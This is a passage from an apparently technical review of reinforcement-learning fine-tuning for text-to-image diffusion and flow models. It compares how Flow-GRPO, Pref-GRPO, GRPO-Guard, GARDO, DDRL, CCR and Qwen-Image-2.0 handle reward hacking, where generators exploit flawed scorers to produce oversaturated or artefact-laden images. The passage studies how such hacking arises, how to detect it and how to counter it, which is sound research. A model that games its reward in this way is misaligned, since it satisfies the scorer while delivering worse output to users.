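ArtifactReward improved realism in every setting and raised the overall WISE score, which gives most weight to whether the image shows what the prompt asks for. With HPS, however, the 7B model's aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

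All four settings made the smaller model more realistic, even without ArtifactReward. For the larger model, HPS alone raised the aesthetic grade but lowered both realism and agreement with the prompt. An imperfect reward may therefore help a weak generator but harm a stronger one, as DanceGRPO's results with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.1-dev also suggested. Adding ArtifactReward raised the larger model's realism above its original level, but agreement with the prompt reached only 0.426, below the original 0.434, so a reward for avoiding artefacts can't be expected to replace one for following the prompt.

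### The disagreement over Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues reported in the Flow-GRPO paper that "very little reward hacking occurred", although they acknowledged occasional cases for certain prompts. Wang and colleagues described their own Flow-GRPO runs as severely hacked.

The KL penalty may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues set its weight to 0.04 for object and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore, which kept the divergence from the original model small and nearly constant. Without the penalty, their images also deteriorated badly on the object and text tasks. The GDRO paper gives the learning rate and batch size for its Flow-GRPO runs, but not the KL weight, so it is unclear whether those runs used a similar penalty.

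The same KL weight can give different results with different methods. Deng and colleagues trained DenseGRPO with the KL weights Liu and colleagues had used for Flow-GRPO, and reported "slight reward hacking" in parts of some tasks. When they rescored Flow-GRPO's released checkpoints with UnifiedReward on general prompts, the object-trained checkpoint scored 3.18, compared with 3.06 for the original model and 3.03 for DenseGRPO. These scores support Liu and colleagues' claim about their own checkpoints, but also suggest that a method that raises the reward further can do more damage under the same penalty.

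Longer training made the images in the GDRO study worse, but it can't fully explain the disagreement. People already rated the quality of Flow-GRPO's images much lower at a text score of 0.87, below the 0.92 that Liu and colleagues reached. The two groups also used different generators, and FLUX.1-dev may have had more detail to lose than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

The two groups also judged quality differently. Liu and colleagues used automatic scorers on DrawBench's general prompts, while Wang and colleagues examined images for the kinds of prompts used in training. Oversized letters appear mainly when a prompt asks for text, so a test on general prompts could easily miss them.

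Automatic scores may also change very little when people see a clear difference. On UnifiedReward's 1-to-5 scales, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 3.76 for coherence and 3.26 for style, and the Flow-GRPO checkpoint at 0.87 scored 3.73 and 3.18, yet the checkpoint won barely half as many quality votes as the original. DeQA, one of Liu and colleagues' quality measures, did no better than chance on the 202 pairs. Liu and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence against misshapen objects or faults limited to certain prompts. A more direct test would be to have people compare their released text checkpoint with the original model on detailed prompts for images with lettering.

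### Faults that the reward may not explain

Some artefacts may come from the training method rather than the scorer. In *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute over-sharpening, grid patterns and irrelevant details in flow-matching models partly to inaccurate rewards and partly to the way methods such as DanceGRPO generate and learn from their samples.

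DanceGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise, which largely fixes the layout. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, anything the images have in common cancels out of the update, leaving mostly differences in fine detail. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that image features and rewards varied less in groups with shared starting noise than in groups where each image had its own. Models trained with shared noise also had lower CLIP and UnifiedReward scores.

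Their other explanation is the random noise added during sampling. When an image scores well, the update moves the velocity towards the noise that helped produce it. This change may not suit the deterministic sampler used after training, so the model's predictions can become inconsistent from one step to the next. A method that changes both sampling and the update reduced low-level faults by 49 per cent and high-level ones by 38 per cent, by the researchers' own measure.

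A fault is clear evidence of reward hacking only if it raises the reward. Researchers could check this by editing the fault out of an image, for example by reducing excess saturation, and scoring the image again. If the score falls, the scorer is rewarding the fault. If the score doesn't change, training may have introduced the fault for another reason.

### Detecting it during training

The easiest way to look for reward hacking is still to track a second scorer, as the 2024 studies did, but this can miss the problem if both scorers share a flaw. Suppose the training score is q + b and the second score is q + k·b, where q is quality as people see it and b is a feature that the training scorer overrates, such as saturation. If training lowers q by 1 and raises b by 2, the training score rises by 1. The second score falls by 1 if k = 0 but rises by 1 if k = 1, which hides the loss of quality.

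In the Janus-Pro experiment, HPS training also raised the LAION aesthetic score, which would have looked like independent confirmation of better images to anyone who didn't also check prompt match. In Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty, UnifiedReward rose from 3.33 to 3.57 even though the images had lost their variety.

The choice of prompts can also hide the problem. As Wang and colleagues' GenEval images lost detail, UnifiedReward's score for prompt match rose from 3.30 to 3.45. The prompts described only a few objects and their properties, so the missing detail didn't count against the images. For this reason, the team left prompt match out when they built a combined measure for GenEval, which they call the corrected score:

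corrected score = r·(û − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the training reward and û is the average of the UnifiedReward scores, including prompt match for the text task. On that task, the corrected score rose from 0.449 for the original model to 0.548 at a text score of 0.87, then fell to 0.481 at a text score of 0.95. This drop reflects the damage from further training, but it depends on subtracting 3. If 2 is subtracted instead, the later checkpoint scores higher than the earlier one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows a trend rather than the exact degree of hacking.

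Human comparisons don't require such a formula, especially when people judge different qualities separately. Participants in the GDRO study also voted on how well the images matched the prompt. GDRO won 33 per cent of the votes, the original model 27 per cent, and the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints 17 and 10 per cent. A single vote for the best image would not have shown whether people objected to missing content or poor rendering.

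Sample images are most informative when the prompts and starting noise stay fixed during training, because any change must then come from the model's weights. Liu and colleagues saved images for the same prompts at regular intervals, which makes gradual changes easier to notice.

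## Remedies for reward hacking and how they tested

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is to stop training before the images get worse. Black and colleagues did this with DDPO, judging by eye when to stop. Early stopping adds no computation, but someone has to notice the damage in time, and the model can end up with a lower reward than another method would have reached with equally good images. A fair test of any other remedy therefore compares it with an earlier checkpoint that has the same reward, taken from a run without the remedy.

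The other baseline is a plain KL penalty, as in DPOK. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, it preserved image quality at a GenEval score of 0.95, but it slows training, and the right weight varies from model to model. Jena and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at high KL weights even when they trained only low-rank corrections. Outperforming a KL penalty at one badly chosen weight is therefore weak evidence that another remedy is better.

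*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses a stricter test than most of those used for the remedies below. It compares a new regulariser with a baseline on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trying KL weights from 1 to 4 for GenEval and from 2 to 6 for text. It compares models only at matched rewards (0.95 and 0.96 for GenEval, 0.96 for text) and measures drift and diversity on 64 images per prompt. It doesn't count a result as a win or a loss if the network that measures the images resembles one used in the reward.

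### Small differences made large

In Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which turns scores of 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273 into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They call this an illusory advantage because noise in the scorer can affect training as strongly as real differences.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

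w_i = (number of wins for image i)/(G − 1)

Wang and colleagues argue that small errors matter less with win rates because win rates spread out between 0 and 1. But GRPO then divides the win rates by their own standard deviation. If the judge ranks the four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The advantages are then −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before, so a trivial difference still counts as much as a large one.

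Win rates limit the effect of outliers. If the scores are 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.300, the last image gets an advantage of 1.73 from its score but only 1.34 from its win rate. This helps when the outlier is a garish image that the scorer overrates. A judge that compares two images side by side may also rank them more accurately than one that scores them separately.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images for each and using a model related to UnifiedReward to evaluate them. They compared the result with a model trained with Flow-GRPO on ordinary scores. The fifth row of the table shows a version that kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them to win rates.

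| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

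Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward's scores. Only 0.70 of those points come from switching to win rates, and the rest come from the pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues still call relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because their sample images drifted much less towards darkness once they used win rates. The judge may account for most of the gain even if win rates are the key to stability, since following prompts is different from avoiding a dark style.

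The table doesn't show whether Pref-GRPO prevents reward hacking. The model trained on HPS v2 produced badly oversaturated images, yet it scored higher than the original model on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. If those three scores didn't reflect the damage to its images, high scores for Pref-GRPO don't rule out similar damage. The benchmark's automatic judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83 per cent of 400 test points, but the paper reports no human comparison of the trained models' images.

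Pref-GRPO tolerates some errors by the judge. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. The judge's comparisons increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

A simpler way to avoid magnifying small differences is to skip the division by the standard deviation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose HPSv3 score was 9.70 before fine-tuning. With GenEval as the reward, the score fell to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it. With text as the reward, it fell to 8.11 with the division and 8.32 without it. Magnified differences therefore explain little of the damage on these two tasks. They may matter more with preference scorers, whose scores for similar images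 lie closer together.

### Clipping that restrains only one side

Clipping should prevent overly large updates at any step, whether the image was good or bad. But *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Flow-GRPO, clipping limited only the updates from bad images.

Let d be how far a step's centre has moved since the image was made, z the noise drawn at that step, and s = σ_t·√Δ the step's standard deviation. The log of the importance ratio is then

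log ρ = d·z/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²)

The first term averages to zero over random draws, but the second is never positive, so the typical ratio falls below 1 as soon as the model changes. A true importance ratio still averages 1 because rare large values make up for the many small ones. Programs that average the log-probabilities over the latent's entries, instead of summing them, lose nearly all of those large values.

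In the earlier example, a latent has 16,384 entries, and the centre of each has moved by a fifth of a standard deviation. The averaged log ratio is −0.02, with a spread of only 0.0016, so almost every sample has a ratio near 0.98. If clipping allows ratios from 0.9999 to 1.0001, the model stops learning from bad images, which are clipped below 0.9999, while updates from good images continue unchecked because those are clipped only above 1.0001.

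Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Flow-GRPO's training records. No samples reached the upper limit at any step, and many passed the lower limit but only at the last step, so clipping hardly acted at the noisier steps. The noise is smallest at the last step, which makes s small and the log ratio very sensitive to changes in the model.

Their correction, RatioNorm, adds back the missing amount and multiplies by s:

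log ρ̂ = s·(log ρ + ‖d‖²/(2s²)) = d·z

The result is symmetric around zero and doesn't depend directly on the step's noise level. GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by the step size, which cuts the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold to 2.5-fold. The corrected quantity is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so it doesn't properly account for images made by an older model. This should matter little in practice, because the ratios stay within about a thousandth of 1.

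The table compares GRPO-Guard with each plain method after the same number of training steps. Quality is the average of HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

| Plain method | Training reward | Reward, plain | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, plain | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, SD 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
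| Flow-GRPO, SD 3.5 Medium | Text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flow-GRPO, SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | Text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The rewards nearly match, so GRPO-Guard's images can't be better simply because it learned less. People also compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall quality. The text experiment also supports the proposed cause. Adding back the missing amount alone slowed the fall in quality considerably, whereas TempFlow-GRPO's step weights sped up training and made quality fall sooner.

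However, none of these runs used a KL penalty, which Flow-GRPO recommends, so they show that better clipping beats no protection but not whether it beats the penalty. GRPO-Guard also used lower learning rates (0.0001 or 0.0002) than the plain methods (0.0003), which may have helped independently of the clipping.

The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval still had a lower PickScore than the original (20.9 against 21.5), and its overall quality was 11 per cent lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a flawed reward. If the scorer gives higher scores to giant letters, training will still move the model towards them, even with good clipping.

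### A penalty that also blocks good changes

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including the ones developers want. For example, if the reference model can't draw ten apples, learning to do so means departing from it. GARDO is designed to penalize only departures that look like reward hacking.

It does this by comparing the training reward with two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each scorer, it works out the share of images in the batch that a given image beats. The measure of suspicion is

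U = (win rate on the training reward) − (average win rate on the other two)

If an image beats 95 per cent of the batch on the text reward but only 30 per cent on the aesthetic score and 40 per cent on ImageReward, U is 0.60. If it beats 95, 90 and 80 per cent on the same three rewards, U is 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest U, starting with the top 10 per cent and adjusting that share during training.

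The method also replaces the reference model with the current model after 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the KL divergence passes a threshold. A run of 2,000 steps therefore uses at least 20 reference models. The penalty covers only changes since the last replacement, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model.

The last part of GARDO protects variety. The DINOv3 network turns each image into a feature vector, and the program measures the distance d_i to the most similar image in the group. It then multiplies each positive advantage by d_i and leaves negative ones alone, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual. If two images have the same positive advantage but distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the more unusual one gets three times the weight. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward, but distances between similar images are usually well below 1. Unless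 the program rescales them, the formula shrinks all the positive advantages, which gives bad images relatively more influence on the update.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on GenEval. The KL run uses a weight of 0.01 and, like the run in the third row, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

| Run | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
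|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and kept much more of the original quality, though its HPSv3 score still fell. He et al. also list the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures. GARDO never maximises them, but it uses them to decide which images to penalise, so they aren't independent of the training. The diversity score isn't either, because DINOv3 both guides the training and measures the result.

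The run with a plain penalty produced better images than GARDO as measured by PickScore and HPSv3, but its GenEval score was only 0.81. The comparison therefore shows that GARDO is faster, but doesn't show that it produces better images at the same reward. In the Flow-GRPO paper, a model with a plain penalty also eventually reached 0.95 on GenEval, and its ImageReward score rose by 0.16, versus 0.12 for GARDO. A longer run with the penalty might also have closed most of the gap here.

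A counting test by He and colleagues supports the idea that a fixed KL penalty blocks new skills. They trained models on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Flow-GRPO reached 9 per cent with a KL weight of 0.04, 27 per cent with 0.01 and 28 per cent with no penalty, while GARDO reached 38 per cent. For eleven objects, GARDO's lead over the run without a penalty shrank to three points, with 18 per cent against 15.

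GARDO also worked with DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, it scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for DiffusionNFT with a plain penalty. Diversity still fell from 21.84 to 14.57, only slightly better than the 13.87 with a plain penalty. The paper has no human study, and the method needs extra scorers that share few errors with the training reward.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also adapts the KL penalty during training. With this adaptive penalty, DiffusionNFT produced sample images with fewer white backgrounds, and the reward stayed high. Training on an object detector typically produces empty backgrounds, so this is an improvement, but sample images are weak evidence of how often such backgrounds occur.

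### Measuring the distance on real images

The usual KL penalty looks only at what the model being trained produces. This causes trouble once the model makes images unlike any that the reference model learned from. The reference model's predictions are then unreliable, and it may happen to agree with the new model about a bad image. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, measure the divergence on data instead. Their method, DDRL, penalises

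KL(p_data‖p_θ) = constant − E_data[log p_θ(x | c)]

The constant doesn't depend on the weights. The remaining term is the likelihood of the data under the model, and the ordinary denoising loss can substitute for it, so in practice DDRL combines reinforcement learning with ordinary training on a set of images or videos. Lee and colleagues did something similar with web images in 2023, as did Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues in their run on 1.5 million prompts, but DDRL gives the combination a clearer justification.

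This divergence also has a weakness, which is that it penalizes the model for making real images too rarely but only indirectly for making bad ones. Suppose the data contain two images equally often, and the model produces each of them a quarter of the time and a garish third image the other half. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, however garish the third image is. The usual KL penalty would be infinite here if the reference model never produced the garish image. In return, DDRL provides a target that stays reliable wherever the model drifts.

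DDRL has had by far the largest human test of any of these remedies. Ye and colleagues trained models to generate high-resolution video, used over a million GPU-hours, and collected ten thousand double-blind human evaluations, in which DDRL's output was the most preferred. This is strong evidence that the method works at scale, but less direct evidence for still images, because viewers may prefer a video for its motion.

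Another experiment tested whether DDRL needs the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues found that starting directly from the pretrained model gave similarly high rewards on VideoAlign, a video scorer, and a diffusion loss of 0.119, against 0.121 with the extra stage. Since DDRL already trains on data, it can apparently combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage. The main limitation is then the supply of good data, because training on mediocre images keeps pulling the model towards them.

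### Rewards that cover too little

The remedies so far keep the reward and change how the model learns from it. A more direct remedy is to add rewards that measure what the original one misses. For example, if a text-recognition reward doesn't score the background, a preference reward can. Hong and colleagues similarly improved realism by adding ArtifactReward to other rewards.

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, r = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, adding CLIP similarity to HPS v2 raised the UniGenBench score from 58.77 to 61.81, slightly above the original model's. The images were less oversaturated, but Wang and colleagues found that the problem hadn't gone away. Adding CLIP to Pref-GRPO raised UniGenBench from 69.46 to 70.02 but lowered PickScore from 23.02 to 22.86.

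The GARDO team tested a reward mixture of 80 per cent text accuracy, 10 per cent aesthetic score and 10 per cent ImageReward, with no KL penalty. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which the team counts in GARDO's favour. But a mixture is meant to give up some text accuracy in exchange for better images, and the team compared only text accuracy, not image quality.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* collects more encouraging figures. Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore alone, with a KL penalty, raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28 but slightly lowered CLIP similarity, from 27.99 to 27.81. DiffusionNFT trained on several rewards reached 1.46 on ImageReward and 28.80 on CLIP similarity. The two runs used different algorithms, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the mixture of rewards.

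DanceGRPO adds the advantages from each reward instead of the raw scores, which keeps any one reward from dominating the sum. A very high score on one reward can still offset a failure on another.

Pareto-guided weighting is meant to avoid trading one reward for another. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose image A scores 1.0 for text and 0 for appearance, B scores 0 and 1.0, and C scores 0.45 on both. None dominates another. But any weighted average of the two rewards gives C 0.45 and gives either A or B at least 0.5, so no choice of weights ranks C first. Comparing images by dominance keeps C among the candidates. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, could then match each dominated image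 with a nearby one on the front and set the direction of training.

Dominance also has weaknesses. With many rewards, almost every image is best on at least one, so few images dominate any others and the comparison does little to rank them. And if all the scorers overrate saturated colours, saturated images end up on the Pareto front.

### The remedies against one another

These papers rarely test one remedy against another. He and colleagues criticise Pref-GRPO as computationally demanding but don't include it in their experiments. GRPO-Guard's tests cover only Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, TempFlow-GRPO's step weights and variants of its own method. Kim and Sim tested their smoothed rewards on reward-gradient methods, and GDRO's user study compared GDRO with plain Flow-GRPO.

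*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another remedy and includes the broadest direct comparison of remedies. (This Zheng is not the lead author of DiffusionNFT.) The team suspects that training loses the benefits of guidance. They measured how reinforcement learning had changed a model's predictions and found that the change lay at an average angle of 93.5 degrees to the direction in which guidance pushes predictions, so it contributed almost nothing along that direction. When they rotated the change towards the guidance direction during sampling, images became clearer and matched their prompts better, but the reward fell.

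Their method, conditional contrast regularisation (CCR), adds fresh noise to the current model's estimate of the clean image. The frozen original model then denoises the result once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two outputs gives the guidance direction at that point, and an extra loss nudges the current model's estimate in that direction.

Zheng and colleagues trained Z-Image, a recent open model, with DiffusionNFT and five kinds of regularisation. The table shows the results for two of their four rewards. DPG measures how well images match long prompts, and DeQA rates visible distortions. The first row shows the original model with strong guidance.

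| Method | GenEval reward | DPG | DeQA | HPS v2.1 reward | DPG | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, guided | 0.667 | 86.0 | 3.92 | 0.279 | 86.0 | 3.92 |
| Small KL penalty | 0.938 | 79.8 | 3.24 | 0.377 | 80.4 | 4.05 |
| Larger KL penalty | 0.952 | 83.3 | 3.17 | 0.350 | 82.8 | 3.38 |
| DDRL | 0.923 | 81.8 | 3.64 | 0.330 | 83.5 | 3.41 |
| GARDO | 0.758 | 79.3 | 3.36 | 0.271 | 76.8 | 2.91 |
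| CCR | 0.960 | 83.1 | 4.33 | 0.367 | 85.3 | 4.46 |

A plain KL penalty performed surprisingly well in this comparison. With GenEval as the reward, the larger penalty beat both DDRL and GARDO on reward and prompt match, and only its DeQA score was lower. DDRL's results were mixed. GARDO did far worse than in its own paper, where it reached 0.95 on GenEval with the same training algorithm but a different model. With HPS v2.1 as the reward, GARDO scored 0.271, above the original model's 0.218 without guidance but below its 0.279 with strong guidance. Either GARDO doesn't transfer well to Z-Image or it needed more tuning than it received.

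The test was not entirely fair to DDRL either, because Zheng and colleagues used images generated by another model, Qwen-Image-2, as DDRL's data. The test therefore checks whether training on an outside set of images helps, but not whether real images would have done better.

CCR had the best combination of reward and quality in the table, but its developers ran the comparison and no people judged the images. Two of the quality measures, DeQA and MANIQA, had failed to detect broken images in the test by Hong and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues also measured sharpness by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. With a mixture of rewards, CCR scored 2,063 on this measure, compared with 1,279 for the original model with strong guidance, although a higher score is better only up to a point.

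The benefit also depends on the model. On Qwen-Image, CCR improved prompt match and image quality at a slightly lower reward (0.933 on GenEval, against 0.947 with a small KL penalty). Its advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model used in most tests of the other remedies, where ordinary training kept moving partly in the guidance direction. Results can also be sensitive to the weight of CCR's extra loss. On Z-Image with mixed rewards, doubling that weight from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the DPG score from 86.8 to 76.2.

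## Reinforcement learning in released image models

Most of the experiments described so far trained low-rank corrections to an open model, using one reward or a small mixture of rewards. Companies that release image models want a single set of weights to produce better portraits, posters, landscapes and edits, and outsiders learn their methods mainly from the companies' technical reports. Two reports from 2026, on Qwen-Image-2.0 and SenseNova-U1.5, describe the reinforcement learning stage in enough detail to compare it with the academic work.

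### From preference pairs to GRPO

In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team still relied mostly on preference pairs. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on carefully selected photorealistic images, followed by a large round of DPO and a small final refinement with GRPO. The team favored DPO because it takes less computation than GRPO.

The next model, Qwen-Image-2.0, used GRPO as its main reinforcement learning method. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 700,000 steps of pretraining at low resolution, 250,000 steps at up to 2,048 pixels, and 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on hand-picked images. Reinforcement learning follows, with three reward models for text-to-image generation and two for editing. The team changed the rewards' weights during training to avoid over-optimising any one of them.

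Their evidence for this stage consists of before-and-after pictures. In April 2026 the model ranked ninth on LMArena, where users choose between two images without knowing which models made them, but that ranking reflects the whole model rather than this stage alone. The fast four-step version may not benefit from reinforcement learning at all, because according to the text its teacher was the base model.

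Zhao and colleagues also applied GRPO to a language model that rewrites short prompts into detailed ones. The rewriter produces several versions of a prompt, the frozen generator makes an image from each, and the rewriter is trained on the images' scores and some rules about the text. The rewriter can still learn to write prompts that produce whatever the scorers overrate, but the generator's weights don't change.

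### The rewards behind Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

A month later, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, gave a much fuller account. (This Xu did not lead the ImageReward paper.) They fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models to rate images from 1 to 5, and took the average rating under the model's own probabilities as the reward:

r(x, c) = Σ_s s·p(s | x, c)

If the model gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is 4.1.

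The prompt-match reward checks objects and counts first, then attributes such as colour, then positions and actions. An image that fails the first check gets a low score whatever else it gets right. An aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture. A portrait reward covers facial attractiveness, skin and hair, and errors such as the wrong number of fingers. Xu and colleagues write that the portrait rubric captures "the standards of human beauty", but they don't describe the annotators, whose taste the generator will learn.

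Xu and colleagues found that a scorer trained on ratings of single images led to cleaner pictures with finer texture than one trained on comparisons of image pairs. Their published evidence is sample pictures for three prompts. They credit the absolute ratings, which record how good an image is, not just which of two is better. This explanation is doubtful because GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score and so discards the absolute level. The datasets also differed in what raters prioritised. People who rated single images explicitly looked for artefacts such as unnatural smoothing, while those who compared pairs gave priority to how well the images matched the prompt.

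To combine the rewards, the team normalises each one within the group of images for a prompt and adds the results, much as DanceGRPO does:

A_i = Σ_k w_k·(r_{k,i} − μ_k)/s_k

where μ_k and s_k are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k, and the weights w_k sum to 1. The weights depend on the type of prompt, so portraits put more weight on the portrait reward and requests for lettering put more on prompt match.

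When each reward is normalised separately within a group, a trivial difference on one reward can cancel a large difference on another. Suppose a group has two images and two equally weighted rewards. Image A scores 5.00 for prompt match and 3.0 for aesthetics, while image B scores 4.98 and 4.0. After normalisation, A's scores are +1 and −1 and B's are −1 and +1, so both images have a combined advantage of zero, although B is clearly the better picture.

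Filtering the prompts before training reduces this problem. The base model generates a group of images for each candidate prompt, and the team keeps only prompts with a large enough gap between the highest and lowest combined reward. A prompt can still pass because its images differ on one reward, even if they nearly tie on the others.

### Failures during training

When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 sampling steps, reward hacking made the images deteriorate within a few iterations. Training on only some of the steps, mostly the noisy early ones, slowed the deterioration, perhaps because a model can exaggerate texture in the late steps without changing what the picture shows. They don't state how many steps they kept.

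Two other failures involved guidance. When the team used it both to generate images and in the training objective, the model eventually collapsed and produced incoherent pictures. When the team used it in neither, the reward rose steadily, but the model gradually lost artistic styles and the ability to draw well-known people, which the reward curve did not show.

The Qwen team chose to use guidance when generating the images but leave it out of the objective. Black and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where reward-weighted training got worse when they trained only the conditional estimate. The models and algorithms differ too much to show which rule is more general, and the Qwen team's evidence for its comparison is again sample images.

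Xu and colleagues also don't specify which loss produced the final model. They call their method GRPO-based but set out the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. They describe a deterministic sampler, which suits DiffusionNFT but doesn't provide the step probabilities that Flow-GRPO needs. The main text doesn't give the number of prompts, the computing time or the weight of any KL penalty.

### Combining two teachers

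The team trained one model for text-to-image generation and another for editing, then combined them by on-policy distillation. A student, which starts as a copy of the base model, generates an image along its own trajectory. At each latent on the way, training moves its predicted velocity towards the one that the relevant teacher predicts there:

L = E[Σ_n ‖v_θ(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_{t_n}, t_n, c)‖²]

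The student trains on latents it generated itself, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. Training doesn't use a scorer, so the student has no reward to exploit, but it can copy any flaws its teachers acquired. The student also learns to imitate the teachers' guided predictions without using guidance itself, so it needs one network run per step instead of two.

Xu and colleagues justify this loss with a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the student's images to match the teacher's. The bound is the root of the velocity error, integrated over time, multiplied by exp(∫L_t dt), where L_t limits how steeply the teacher's velocity changes between neighbouring latents. If L_t were 5 throughout, the multiplier would be about 148. The bound shows that a perfect match in velocity gives the same images, but it may guarantee little when the match is close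 but imperfect.

The team tried the simpler approach of training one model on both tasks and all the rewards at once. They judged the distilled model better based on sample pictures, but reported no scores for the comparison.

### Automatic scores and blind votes

The table compares the base model with the final one. The first six rows are automatic scores from Qwen-Image-Bench, whose judge model was trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists. The last two rows are ratings from arenas where users vote on pairs of images without knowing which models made them.

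| Measure | Base model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | +2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | +1.57 |
| Prompt match | 57.64 | 59.28 | +1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | +4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | +6.72 |
| Overall automatic score | 55.23 | 57.84 | +2.61 |
| Blind votes, text-to-image | 1115 | 1193 | +78 |
| Blind votes, editing | 1256 | 1349 | +93 |

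The two smallest gains are in aesthetics and prompt match, even though the rewards explicitly target both. The benchmark may define these qualities differently than the rewards do, or the base model may have had less room to improve on them. With the overall gain, the model passed four competitors in the team's table, including Seedream 5.0 (57.22), but remained well behind GPT Image 2 (64.69).

The votes are better evidence because voters didn't know which model made which image. Arena ratings follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so a 78-point lead means users should prefer the final model's image 61 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for editing. These are solid gains, though well below the 83 per cent that PickScore implied for Flow-GRPO on a different model.

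Neither kind of figure isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the final model has also been distilled and has absorbed the effect of guidance. Xu and colleagues give no scores for the teachers alone and don't say in their text how many votes the ratings are based on. The before-and-after gains are the team's own figures, and other researchers have not confirmed them.

### Four specialists in SenseNova-U1.5

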